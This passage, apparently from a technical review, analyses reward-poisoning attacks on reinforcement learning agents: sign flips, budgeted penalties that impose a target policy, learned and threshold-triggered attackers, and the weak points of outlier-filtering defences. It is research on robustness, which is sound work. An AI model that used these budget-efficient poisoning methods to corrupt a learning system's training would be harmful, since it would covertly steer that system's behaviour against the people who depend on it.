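The 2018 paper also contains a small test of bounded corruption, as part of a defence. To counter the false observations, Han and colleagues raised each positive reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, whenever the agent had not chosen its action at random. They report that an error of this size could delay an unattacked agent but did not stop it from learning the optimal actions. The bonus never exceeds 0.05 and favours actions that the agent already prefers, so an attacker with the same bound could probably do more harm by penalising those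 actions.

### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

Several recent experiments falsify rewards by a fixed rule, without following the agent's progress, but they use other kinds of learner.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) tests tabular Q-learning in Taxi, where the agent has to deliver a passenger. With a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, the agent observes a large negative reward for a successful delivery, while all other rewards stay the same. As in the grid world, the attacker changes at most one reward per episode. This attack is stronger than a flip because the penalty can be much larger than the true reward. As in Maity and Mitra's example, a penalty more than nine times the true reward makes the average observed reward for a delivery negative at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

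*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) applies a one-sided flip to the training data of a learner that imitates recorded behaviour. In a chosen share of the recorded trajectories, it reverses the sign of every positive reward and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The effect of this rule on a DQN would depend heavily on the task. In CartPole it would flip every reward in the affected episodes, while in MountainCar, which has no positive rewards, it would change nothing.

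Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, corrupted rewards physically. They ran Q-learning on a microcontroller and briefly disturbed its power supply or clock while it was calculating. In the tabular versions, the chip computes the reward itself, and these faults could corrupt that computation. In the deep version, the training faults they report corrupted the network's stored weights. They also tested a common protection against hardware faults, which keeps three copies of the Q-table and takes a majority vote. The vote corrects an error in one copy, but it can't correct a false reward, because all three copies receive the same one.

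Their most damaging example shows why a bound on the corruption matters. In a simulated traffic-light controller, a single injected infinite value increased vehicles' accumulated waiting time 148-fold, although it corrupted less than 4% of the Q-table. A later finite reward can't repair an infinite entry, because averaging the two still gives infinity. After a sign flip, the estimate stays finite and can recover.

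## Flips compared with penalties on chosen actions under one budget

Han and colleagues' attacker had to know the network's estimates before choosing a reward to flip. Xu and colleagues studied black-box attackers, who lack this knowledge and store at most one policy. Each of their attacks follows a fixed rule, so the agent learns in the same corrupted decision process until the budget runs out.

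### Three rules for changing a reward

Under the simplest rule, the attacker adds the same amount to the reward with a fixed probability $\kappa$ at every step, whatever the agent does. Xu and colleagues use this random shift as a baseline.

Their other two rules depend on a policy $\pi^\dagger$ that the attacker picks before training. In the action evasion attack, the attacker penalises the agent for agreeing with this policy:

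$$c_t = -\Delta \ \text{ if } a_t = \pi^\dagger(s_t), \qquad c_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

In the action inducing attack, the attacker does the reverse, subtracting $\Delta$ whenever the agent's action differs from $\pi^\dagger(s_t)$.

A black-box attacker does not know which policies are good, so $\pi^\dagger$ is arbitrary. In their May 2022 preprint, Xu and colleagues generate it by initialising a learning algorithm at random. The policy must stay fixed and give the same action every time the agent returns to a state. If the attacker drew a new random action at each step, every action would be penalised equally often, and the attack would be no better than a random shift.

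Xu and colleagues explain the evasion attack with a maze in which only one direction at each crossroads leads to the exit. At each position, the attacker penalises the direction given by $\pi^\dagger$. With 10 crossroads on the route and four directions at each, an arbitrary $\pi^\dagger$ has a 94% chance of ruling out the correct direction at least once, in which case the agent never gets out. In an open field, however, the agent can avoid the penalised moves by taking a slightly longer route.

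The inducing attack also works in the open field. It teaches the agent to follow $\pi^\dagger$ itself, which in effect means moving in a fixed, arbitrary direction from each cell. Such a path usually runs into a wall or a loop before it reaches the exit. The attacker does not care which bad policy the agent learns. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) addresses the harder aim of imposing a chosen policy, which is covered with the adaptive attacks below.

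In CartPole, the two attacks are the same because there are only two actions. Penalising the agent for pushing left in some state is the same as penalising it for not pushing right, so evading $\pi^\dagger$ means following the opposite policy.

### When a constant shift can work

If the attacker adds $c$ to a random share $\kappa$ of the rewards, a policy with an expected episode length $L$ gains $\kappa c L$ in undiscounted return. As shown earlier, this achieves nothing if all episodes are equally long, or if the addition favours policies that are already good. Otherwise, a bad policy overtakes a good one when

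$$\kappa c\,(L_{\text{bad}} - L_{\text{good}}) > V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}$$

The average shift per step must therefore exceed the gap in return divided by the difference in episode length. The threshold is 1 in Acrobot, as in CartPole and MountainCar, because each extra step changes the return by one point. The table shows the results under the limits that Xu and colleagues set for their DQN experiments. The last column is calculated from the formula.

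| Task | Training steps | $\Delta$ | Limit on total change per episode | Share of steps a random shift must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80,000 | 5 | 500 | 20% |
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 2.5 | 200 | 40% |
| Acrobot | 80,000 | 4 | 500 | 25% |
| LunarLander | 120,000 | 4 | 800 | depends on the policies |

At the largest allowed budget, 20% of steps, a random shift makes all policies tie in CartPole and leaves the best policy unchanged in MountainCar and Acrobot. The effect in LunarLander is less clear. Suppose landing scores 200 after 300 steps, while hovering until the 1,000-step limit scores −100. Hovering scores 300 less but lasts 700 steps longer, a gap of about 0.43 per extra step, so adding 4 to just under 11% of the rewards would make hovering look better.

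The effect of shifting the rewards depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues attacked a dueling DQN in Acrobot with no limit on the number of changes. When they added to the rewards, the agent learned much worse policies as the amount grew, because long episodes are bad in Acrobot. When they subtracted from the rewards, the agent still found the best policy. In the main experiments, they tried both signs and reported whichever hurt the agent more, so a wrong sign cannot explain the baseline's poor results.

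A reward shift that doesn't change the best policy can still affect how quickly the agent finds it. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant $b$ to every reward is equivalent to starting the Q-network $b/(1-\gamma)$ lower. A positive shift therefore discourages exploration, as flipped rewards may do in MountainCar, and a negative shift encourages it. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, subtracting a constant made Q-learning find the goal much faster.

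In MountainCar, for example, adding 2.5 to each of 10% of the rewards raises the average reward from −1 to −0.75. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, never reaching the flag would be worth −75 instead of −100. To an agent whose estimates start near zero, untried actions would look 25 points less attractive by comparison. The agent might therefore take longer to find the flag, but Xu and colleagues' best-policy score would not reflect that delay.

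### Why penalties need few changes

The attacker uses up its budget only when the agent takes a penalized action. If the penalty is large enough, the agent learns to avoid those actions, and the attacker then has almost no rewards left to change. Xu and colleagues derive two design principles from this. The policies that look best under the corrupted rewards must have a low true return, and the attacker must leave the rewards for following them unchanged.

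They turn the second principle into a bound. Suppose that, with probability $1-q$, the learner departs from the best policy of the corrupted decision process on at most a share $\eta$ of all $T$ steps. For tasks with a finite set of actions, both penalty attacks then need an expected number of changes of at most

$$C \le (1-q)\,\eta\,T + q\,T$$

The last term covers the case where learning fails and the attacker may have to change every reward. With $\eta = 0.03$ and $q = 0.05$, the bound is 7.9% of all steps, and most of that bound comes from the small chance that learning fails.

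Once a DQN has adapted to the attack, the number of rewards the attacker must change depends on how much the agent explores. If it acts at random on 10% of steps in MountainCar, which has three actions, the evasion attack requires one change per 30 steps and the inducing attack one per 15. In LunarLander, which has four actions, the rates are one per 40 and one per 13. At these rates, a budget of 2% of all steps would run out before the end of the run, and the agent would then receive true rewards for the actions it had learned to avoid. If exploration fades to nearly zero, the attack requires fewer changes, and the agent is also less likely to learn that the penalties have stopped.

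Xu and colleagues counted the corrupted steps per epoch in MountainCar, using a penalty of 10 and no limit on the number of changes. For both attacks, the count fell during training and approached zero.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a related result for linear decision processes. Their attacker also leaves rewards unchanged while the agent takes target actions, and a no-regret learner, whose average loss from wrong choices shrinks towards zero, takes other actions in an ever smaller share of episodes. If the learner departs from the target in about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ episodes, the attacker has to act in 1% of 10,000 episodes but only 0.1% of a million. In a process that fails their attackability test, the total change to rewards must grow in proportion to training length, even against a standard, undefended learner. A DQN that always explores at the same rate is not a no-regret learner,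 so the attacker has to keep changing rewards at a constant rate.

Bonuses lack this advantage, because when they succeed the agent constantly takes the rewarded actions, and each one uses some of the attacker's budget. The preprint includes a variant in which the attacker adds $\Delta$ whenever the agent agrees with an arbitrary policy $\pi^\dagger$. In CartPole it had no effect, however large the bonus. A policy that balances the pole for 500 steps and agrees with $\pi^\dagger$ half the time collects 250 bonuses, while one that follows $\pi^\dagger$ and drops the pole after 10 steps collects only 10. The corresponding penalty attack made the agent's best score very low.

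### How large the penalty must be

A penalty works only if a good policy that incurs it looks worse than a bad policy that avoids it. In MountainCar, the best policy scores about −100 in 100 steps and a policy that never reaches the flag scores −200, so the penalties over those 100 steps must total more than 100. With $\Delta = 2.5$, a rough estimate is that this takes at least 41 penalised steps.

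If $\pi^\dagger$ agrees with the good policy only by chance, it does so on about 33 steps. The evasion attack lowers the good policy's apparent score to −183, which is still better than −200. The inducing attack penalises the other 67 steps and lowers the score to −267. If $\pi^\dagger$ is a good policy that chooses the same actions, the evasion attack penalises all 100 steps and lowers the score to −350. This estimate is crude, because good policies differ and the agent could look for one that incurs fewer penalties. But it fits the results against a dueling DQN in MountainCar, where the inducing attack did more damage than the evasion attack when $\pi^\dagger$ was arbitrary.

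Xu and colleagues also varied $\Delta$ without limiting the number of changes. Small penalties did little damage, larger ones did more, and beyond a certain size the damage levelled off. At that point the agent already avoids the penalised actions, so raising the penalty makes no difference.

### Results for double and dueling DQNs

The main experiments on DQNs used the settings in the table above. Xu and colleagues compared a dueling DQN with a double DQN that also had the dueling architecture, so the two learners differed only in how they calculated targets. In a run of 80,000 steps, the budgets allowed between 400 and 16,000 changes. An attacker who had reached the budget, or the limit for the current episode, could not change the reward. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and averaged the scores.

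They write that they kept the limit per episode below the difference between the best and worst possible returns, but their limits are higher than this difference for MountainCar (200 against 100) and Acrobot (500 against 400). This probably matters little, since when they varied the limit for a dueling DQN in these two tasks, the results hardly changed unless the limit was very small.

The random shift usually left the agent's score about the same as it was with no attack, as the formula predicts. Both penalty attacks usually lowered the score considerably, but which one lowered it more depended on the task and the learner.

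An attacker who already has a good policy can do more damage. Xu and colleagues gave the evasion attack an expert policy that the attacker had trained in the same environment with the other type of DQN. The dueling DQN in MountainCar never scored better than −200 at a budget of 4%, and the double DQN in Acrobot never scored better than −500 at 2%. Both are the worst possible scores for those tasks. These attackers know far more about the task than a black-box attacker, so the results do not show what an arbitrary policy can achieve.

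An expert policy weakens the inducing attack, which would then teach the agent to play well.

The attacks failed in LunarLander against the dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner may not satisfy their assumption that it learns efficiently. Their preprint instead reports a failure against the double DQN, and only for the evasion attack with an arbitrary policy. The same attack worked with an expert policy. Another possible explanation is that LunarLander resembles the open field. If an arbitrary policy rules out one of the craft's four actions in each state, the agent may still be able to land with the other three, whereas an expert policy rules out the actions that matter. This is only a guess, since the two versions differ on which learner the attacks failed against.

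The preprint also reports that the inducing attack failed against the double DQN in Acrobot. In both Acrobot and MountainCar, bonuses did more damage to the double DQN, and penalties did more to the dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suspect that the double DQN tries inferior actions more often, which would use up a penalty attacker's budget faster.

### Flips with a budget of 1%

Xu and colleagues also tested plain flips, but on TD3, SAC and DDPG rather than a DQN. These three actor-critic algorithms can handle continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint. In tasks with continuous actions, the evasion attack penalises actions within a set distance of the one $\pi^\dagger$ would choose.

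One of the tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The attacker could change the rewards at 1% of 600,000 steps, and penalties were limited to 25. The table gives the average score of the best policy the agent reached.

| Learner in Hopper | No attack | Random shift | Flips | Evasion attack | Inducing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 | 159 | 963 |
| SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 | 2,220 | 2,224 |

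Flips lowered TD3's score by about 10%, while the evasion attack lowered it by 95%. SAC scored slightly higher under flips than without an attack, which must be chance. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, flips lowered the score by about 20%, from 9,341 to 7,463 for DDPG and from 9,610 to 7,603 for TD3. The random shift did more damage than flips to DDPG and about the same to TD3. Xu and colleagues conclude that flips are an inefficient attack, comparable to their baseline.

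The results for penalties vary more than the averages suggest. For SAC at 1%, Xu and colleagues report variances between runs of 1,134 for the evasion attack and 1,118 for the inducing attack. These figures look more like standard deviations, which would mean that the attacks ruined some runs and hardly affected others. At 2%, the evasion attack reduced SAC's average to 55, but the average under the inducing attack rose to 2,901. The evasion attack also needed enough budget to succeed against TD3, which still scored 2,845 at 0.5%.

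### What the comparison leaves open

The flip attacker changed every reward until the budget ran out, so all 6,000 flips came in the first 1% of training. The agent then had 594,000 steps of true rewards in which to recover. If its buffer was large enough to hold the whole run, flipped transitions made up 10% of it after 60,000 steps and 1% at the end. An attacker using penalties changes the reward only when the agent takes certain actions, so the same budget lasts longer, especially once the agent has begun to avoid those actions.

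Scoring the best policy ever reached favoured this recovery, since an attack confined to the start of training lowers that score only if the damage lasts. Xu and colleagues averaged the reward per episode over all of training, which would also reveal a delay, in a separate comparison on a swimming robot trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The average fell from 30.1 to 14.8 under the evasion attack with an arbitrary policy and to −2.2 with an expert one. An earlier attack that inspects each training batch, held to the same limits, lowered it only to 25.5. Xu and colleagues did not measure flips this way.

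The attackers were also allowed to change the same number of rewards, but not by the same amount. Xu and colleagues set no limit on the size of a flip, but a flip always changes a reward by twice the reward's size. A trained agent in Hopper earns about 3.5 per step, so a flip changes its reward by about 7, while a penalty changes it by 25. Over 6,000 steps, the total change is at most about 42,000 for flips and 150,000 for penalties.

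Plain flips would probably have failed even with a better schedule. Flipping 1% of rewards, spread evenly over training, would have multiplied every policy's value by 0.98 and left the ranking unchanged. Xu and colleagues' main objection to full flips is that the attacker has to keep using its budget on the behaviour the attack teaches. That objection does not depend on the flaws in their test.

Flipping rewards only for chosen actions might help more, depending on the task. A flip in CartPole acts as a penalty of 2, so the attacker can run an evasion attack with flips alone. Balancing the pole while agreeing with $\pi^\dagger$ half the time would then earn nothing on average, while dropping it after 10 steps without ever agreeing would earn 10. The agent could escape the attack by finding a way to balance the pole that agrees with $\pi^\dagger$ less often. In MountainCar, a flip acts as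 a bonus, so the attacker can only encourage an action and has to keep flipping its rewards for as long as the agent takes it. Xu and colleagues did not test either version.

### Flips as a test of robustness

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison because other researchers had used flips to test a defence. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed Filtered Policy Gradient, which discards training data whose gradients look like outliers. They compared it with TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on six simulated robots. Their attacker corrupted 1% of episodes, flipping the rewards and multiplying them by a factor $m$. They tried values of $m$ from 1 to 64 and kept the one that did the most damage to each learner.

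On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO learned about as well as it did without an attack when $m$ was 1, 2 or 4, but it failed completely when $m$ was 64, the most damaging factor in all six tasks. Filtered Policy Gradient matched TRPO's normal performance with and without the attack. With $m = 100$, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards under TRPO but still learned to run forwards under the filtered method.

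If every episode has a true return of 1, the average observed return at factor $m$ is $0.99 - 0.01m$. This is 0.98 for plain flips and 0.95 for $m = 4$. It becomes negative only above $m = 99$, which fits the backward run at 100. At $m = 64$ the average is still 0.35, but the standard deviation is about 6.5, or 18 times the average. TRPO therefore probably failed at 64 because a few huge false returns obscured the true ones, rather than because bad policies looked better on average.

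Xu and colleagues warn that testing a defence against weak attacks can give "a false sense of security", and they cite their own flip results as evidence that Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test was weak. But Xu and colleagues tested plain flips ($m = 1$), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2021 to hardly affect TRPO. The 2021 test relied on amplified flips, which made an undefended learner fail in every task.

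The warning is still partly justified, because the 2021 test covered only one family of attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that their filter detected more of the false data as $m$ grew, so the most damaging flips were also the easiest to detect. A penalty of 25 in Hopper changes a reward by about seven times its usual size, much less than flipping the reward and multiplying it by 64. Neither paper tests whether the filter would detect such penalties.

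The guarantee for Filtered Policy Gradient might not cover these attacks either. It applies to an attacker who may do anything within a fixed share of episodes, whereas Xu and colleagues limit the share of steps. In Hopper, where episodes last up to 1,000 steps, corrupting 1% of steps could mean changing 10 rewards in every episode. All episodes would then be corrupted, and the guarantee would be of no use.

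Researchers still use sign flips in such tests, sometimes with better targeting. The attacker in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* corrupts rewards only while the agent is performing well. This comes closer to penalising chosen actions, but the attacker has to know the environment and the learning algorithm.

Weak attacks may also be more useful for training a defence than for testing one. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a model against simulated attackers on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. A model trained against a weaker type of attack also learned to withstand a stronger one. This setting is much simpler than a DQN's, and showing the result required testing the model against the stronger attack.

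## Attacks that adapt to what the agent has learned

The penalty attacks of Xu and colleagues follow the same rule throughout training. On the five-state chain, attackers who watched the agent's estimates did much better, but that agent kept its Q-values in a small table. A DQN's estimates depend on thousands of weights and a large replay buffer, so it's much harder to predict how a false reward will change them.

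### A learned attacker against a trained DQN

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on a DQN in CartPole. They first trained the agent on true rewards until it balanced the pole for 200 steps, their maximum episode length. The agent then continued training while an attacker changed its rewards. The attack was designed to make the agent perform as badly as possible, with no particular target policy.

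The attacker solves a reinforcement learning problem of its own. At each step it observes the victim's latest transition and internal state, then chooses the amount $\delta_t$ to add to the reward. Its penalty is the total reward that the victim's current policy would earn in an evaluation, so it learns to lower that total. It learns with TD3, as in the search for better attacks on the chain.

A DQN's internal state consists of the network's weights and the contents of the replay buffer. A CartPole network with two hidden layers of 64 units, for example, has 4,610 weights, and a buffer of 10,000 transitions adds about 100,000 numbers. To give the attacker less to observe, Zhang and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which leaves 130 trainable weights in a network of this size.

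They compared the learned attacker with one that subtracts 1.1 at every step, turning the usual reward of +1 into −0.1, which is just enough to make short episodes better than long ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from balancing the pole for 200 steps is 77 higher than from dropping it after 10 under the true rewards, but 7.7 lower under the corrupted rewards. The constant attack therefore reverses the agent's preference, but the difference the agent has to learn from is only a tenth as large.

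Zhang and colleagues report that performance fell "much faster" under the learned attacker. They plot the two declines but don't quantify the difference.

They also don't describe the strategy that the attacker learned, but the frozen network suggests one possibility. With fixed features $\phi(s)$, each action's Q-value is a weighted sum $Q(s,a) = w_a^{\top}\phi(s)$. If the attacker adds $c$ to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the next update changes that action's value in any other state $s''$ by an extra

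$$\alpha\, c\; \phi(s)^{\top}\phi(s'')$$

and leaves the other action's value alone. Suppose the agent makes five updates for left pushes and five for right pushes, in states similar enough that each update passes on a tenth of $c$. The constant attack lowers both values by 0.55, so the gap between them stays the same. An attacker who subtracts 1.1 for left pushes and adds 1.1 for right pushes shifts the gap by 1.1. In many states this would be enough to make the agent push right every time, and the pole would soon fall.

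This small test shows that a learned attack on a DQN is possible, but little more. It covers one task and a simplified network, and its only baseline is weak. A fixed penalty for left pushes might have worked just as quickly. In an ordinary DQN the features also change during training, which would make the effect of each false reward harder to predict. Since the constant attacker changes every reward, the comparison doesn't show whether a learned attacker could succeed with a small budget.

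The learned attacker also needs a lot of training. Zhang and colleagues trained attackers for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. On tabular chains and a grid world, where the attacker had to impose particular actions, attackers trained with TD3 never got the agent to learn all of them unless they started from a hand-built attack. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these attackers rarely found the states they needed to target. Lowering a CartPole agent's score is easier than imposing particular actions.

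### Imposing a chosen policy with penalties

Xu and Singh give their attacker much less information. Like the attacker of Xu and colleagues, it is black-box in the strict sense. It has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and changes each reward by

$$c_t = -\Delta\, d\big(a_t, \pi^\dagger(s_t)\big)$$

For discrete actions, $d$ is 0 if the agent takes the target action and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions, $d$ is the distance between the agent's action and the target action, divided by the largest possible distance. The discrete case is the action inducing attack from the earlier comparison, except that the attacker now cares which policy the agent learns.

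Xu and Singh call this an adaptive attack, but Zhang and colleagues would class it as non-adaptive because the change to the reward depends only on the current state and action. Only the amount of corruption adapts, falling as the agent learns to follow the target policy.

Without discounting, a policy that departs from the target $D$ times per episode loses $\Delta D$ in apparent return, while the target policy loses nothing. The target policy therefore looks better than a rival policy $\pi$ when

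$$\Delta > \frac{V^{\pi} - V^{\pi^\dagger}}{D}$$

In MountainCar, Xu and Singh used an expert target policy that scored −101 and a medium one that scored −156. With $\Delta = 5$, an attacker imposing the medium policy can make the expert policy look worse if the two differ on more than 11 steps per episode. Xu and Singh prove that their rule gives the target policy the largest possible lead over its rivals among rules that leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and keep every other change within $\Delta \cdot d$.

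They limit the total size of the changes, which they call $C$, rather than the number of steps changed. If the agent departs from the target on a fraction $u$ of $T$ steps, the total for discrete actions is $\Delta u T$, so at the same $\Delta$, a more successful attack also changes the rewards less in total.

The table shows how often two DQNs chose actions that differed from the target policy's when the penalty was 5 and the total had no limit. The random target policies usually perform badly, while the medium and expert ones come from earlier training.

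| Task and learner | Target policy | Different actions, no attack | Different actions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | random | 68% | 2% |
| | medium | 36% | 8% |
| | expert | 33% | 9% |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | random | 53% | 11% |
| | medium | 41% | 23% |
| | expert | 44% | 24% |

The attack's effect is clearest for the random target in Acrobot. Without an attack, the agent took the target action about a third of the time, as expected by chance with three actions. The attack raised this to 98%. The result for the expert target is less striking because the agent already chose the expert's action two thirds of the time without an attack.

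The attack worked less well in CartPole, perhaps because the penalty is large compared with the reward of 1 per step. Longer episodes increase the agent's total reward only if it matches the target policy on more than 80% of steps. An agent that matches it half the time receives an average of −1.5 per step, so it does best to end the episode quickly. It could therefore learn to drop the pole before it learns to imitate a policy that balances it.

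Xu and Singh also tested actor-critic learners. In Hopper, a penalty of up to 20 reduced the average distance between DDPG's actions and the target actions from 0.42 to 0.08 for a random target and from 0.52 to 0.21 for an expert one. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, a penalty of up to 30 reduced the distance for SAC from 0.31 to 0.10 for a random target and from 0.54 to 0.30 for an expert one.

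### Spending the budget early or as needed

Xu and Singh used a greedy attack as a baseline. It adds $\Delta$ to the reward when the agent takes the target action and subtracts $\Delta$ when it does not. This makes the target action look better by $2\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, but the attacker has to change every reward.

They compared the two attacks on a double dueling DQN in MountainCar, with 240,000 training steps and $\Delta = 3$. The largest budget allowed an average change of 0.3 per step, or 72,000 in total. The greedy attacker uses all of this in the first 24,000 steps, and the agent receives true rewards for the remaining 216,000. If the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target falls steadily from 67% to 5% over the first 20,000 steps and then stays at 5%, the penalty attacker changes 18,200 rewards in the whole run and never reaches the limit.

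The penalty attack was more effective than the greedy attack at the same budget. In Xu and Singh's training logs, the agent's actions quickly moved close to the target under the penalty attack and stayed there for a long time. They moved away slowly late in training, but remained closer to the target than without an attack. Under the greedy attack, they moved away much sooner and faster, and sometimes ended up further from the target than without an attack.

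Xu and Singh explain that once the greedy attacker stops, all the true rewards contradict what the agent has learned, including those for the target actions it takes most of the time. Under the penalty attack, the rewards for target actions were always true. The agent has false estimates only for actions it rarely tries, so it corrects them slowly.

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a task never ends and has only one state. The target action gives a reward of −1 and the only other action gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 3$, a table-based learner ends up with these values:

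| Attack | Target action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | −100 | −102 |
| Greedy | 200 | 195 |

Once the attacker stops, the agent attacked by the greedy rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers its estimate of the target action by about 0.3 each time it takes that action. After 17 steps the other action has the higher estimate, and the agent switches to it without needing to explore.

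After the penalty attack, the estimate for the target action stays at −100, which is the true value of that policy. The agent must try the other action 11 times before that action's estimate rises above −100. If the agent tries it on 5% of steps, this takes about 220 steps. A DQN's replay buffer would delay the recovery in both cases.

Even with an unlimited budget, the greedy attack may teach the wrong policy. In MountainCar, adding 3 for target actions turns the usual reward of −1 per step into +2, so longer episodes can earn more. An expert target policy that reaches the flag in 101 steps then earns 202. A policy that avoids the flag for all 200 steps earns 400, minus 6 for each step on which it departs from the target, so it earns more than the expert if it departs on fewer than 33 steps. The penalty attack doesn't reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

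Corrupting rewards early can still work if the attacker doesn't withdraw the false rewards abruptly. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack on linear decision processes. In the first stage, the attacker changes rewards for both target and other actions until the target policy looks best. In the second, it penalises other actions and adds a limited series of corrections to the rewards for target actions, to compensate for the change.

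If the first stage lasts about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ episodes, they prove that the total change grows at most roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound on the average change per episode is about a third as large over a million episodes as over 10,000. The proof assumes a learner that builds an optimistic model of the environment, so it does not cover a DQN.

### A wireless controller attacked when it performs well

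An attacker can also wait until the agent is doing well. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, from April 2026, tests this on a simulated radio transmitter that shares a frequency band with licensed users. The agent sets the transmitter's beam and adjusts a reflecting surface that directs the signal around an obstacle. Its reward is the total data rate at the receivers, minus a penalty if the surface amplifies signals without enough stored energy.

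The learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), not a DQN. But SAC also trains Q-networks on transitions from a replay buffer, so a false reward distorts their targets much as it would in a DQN.

The attacker sets a threshold $A_T$ and interferes only when the agent's estimated performance exceeds it. An invert attack flips the reward's sign, and a scale attack multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* describes the trigger both as an estimated Q-value and as a recent average reward. An attacker can calculate the average from the rewards alone but needs access to the agent's network to obtain its Q-values. The thresholds of 0.5 and 1.8 seem more suited to an average reward, since the task has no natural end and the experiments use $\gamma = 1$.

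Both attacks lowered the average data rate over ten runs with different random seeds. The paper plots the losses without stating their size. A higher threshold reduced the damage because the attacker interfered less often. At $A_T = 1.8$, scaling rewards down did more damage than inverting them, although inversion changes each reward by more. According to the paper, this is because scaling consistently makes good actions less rewarding.

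Another possible explanation is the trigger. Suppose the attacker averages the last ten rewards the agent received, and all of them are 2. Inverting the next reward lowers the average to 1.6, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the attack stops. Halving the reward lowers the average only to 1.9, so the attacker can strike again. With a factor of 0.9, the attacker can change ten rewards in a row before the average falls to the threshold. A milder attack may therefore last longer and affect more of the agent's good actions.

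The attacker also tried scaling factors drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.9. The agent performed worse and more erratically than with a fixed factor, but it kept learning.

### Clipping rewards and discarding outliers

The proposed defence assumes that the first ten rewards it collects are true and calculates their mean and standard deviation. It then clips each new reward to the range from −2 to 2. If the result lies more than $\chi$ standard deviations from the mean, the agent discards the whole transition. Otherwise it stores the transition and updates the mean and standard deviation.

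In a test against the invert attack at $A_T = 0.5$, the defended agent achieved a higher and more stable data rate than the undefended one. The paper again plots the results without giving numerical values. It reports that a strict filter with $\chi = 1$ removed false rewards without harming normal learning.

The filter probably provided more of the protection than the clipping, because inverting a reward of 1 gives −1, which is still inside the allowed range. If accepted rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the filter with $\chi = 2$ accepts rewards between 0.4 and 1.6. It therefore rejects the inverted reward but accepts a reward that the attacker has halved to 0.5. The published defence test covers only inversion, although scaling did more damage at the higher threshold.

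Setting $\chi = 1$ would narrow the accepted range to between 0.7 and 1.3 and catch the halved reward, but it would also discard about a third of true rewards if they follow a normal distribution. The remaining rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the range would narrow further once the filter computes its statistics from them alone. This did not visibly harm the agent in the published test, but it could be a problem over longer training or when rewards change as the agent improves.

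The defence also relies on the first ten rewards being true. An attacker who inverts them could give the filter a mean of −1, and the filter would then reject true rewards near 1 as outliers. Even when the filter works as intended, an attacker who falsifies the rewards for the agent's best actions can prevent it from learning from them, because the agent discards each transition along with its false reward.

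### Striking when two critics disagree

*When Critics Disagree* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) tests a different trigger on a similar wireless task. SAC has two Q-networks, called critics, that estimate the value of the same action. When their disagreement is in the top quarter of its last 200 values, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability $p$.

With $p = 0.5$ and a subtraction of 1.5, this attack did more damage than one that changed rewards every second step. It should have needed to change the reward on only about one step in eight, because a quarter of steps qualify and the attacker acts on half of those. Tashman and Cherkaoui argue that the attack works because it targets uncertain states, where a false reward has more influence.

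But the periodic attack is a weak baseline in this task because it ignores which action the agent took. It therefore acts like the random shift described earlier, which in theory cannot change the best policy in a task that never ends. The new attack penalises some actions more often than others, which could explain its advantage even if uncertainty had no special effect. Comparing the new attack with random penalties on chosen actions would help separate the two explanations.

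They also compared it with an earlier attack that changes rewards when the agent is exploring heavily. The earlier attack did less damage, which they attribute to the agent exploring less as training goes on. The critics can still disagree later in training, so the newer attack has more opportunities. A standard DQN has no second critic, so an attacker would need another measure of the agent's uncertainty.

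### What each attacker needs to know

The attacks differ widely in the access they require.

| Attack | Needed before training | Observed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | Rough size of the rewards | Nothing |
| Learned attacker in CartPole | Environment and learner to practise on | Transitions and the learner's internal state |
| Penalties for leaving a target policy | Target policy | States and actions |
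| Inverting or scaling good rewards | Performance threshold | Rewards, or the agent's Q-values |
| Penalties when critics disagree | Size of penalty | Rewards and both critics' estimates |

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* assumes that its attacker also knows the environment and the learning algorithm, but a trigger based on average reward would not use that knowledge. Xu and Singh's attacker doesn't need to see the reward, because the penalty depends only on the state and action. To invert a reward, an attacker must know its value or at least be able to reverse the signal that carries it.

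A useful target policy may be harder to obtain. Xu and Singh trained their medium and expert policies in the environment beforehand. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained theirs in copies of the environment with different rewards, such as a version of MountainCar with the goal on the opposite hill. An attacker who cannot use the environment, or a good simulation of it, might have to settle for a random or hand-written policy.

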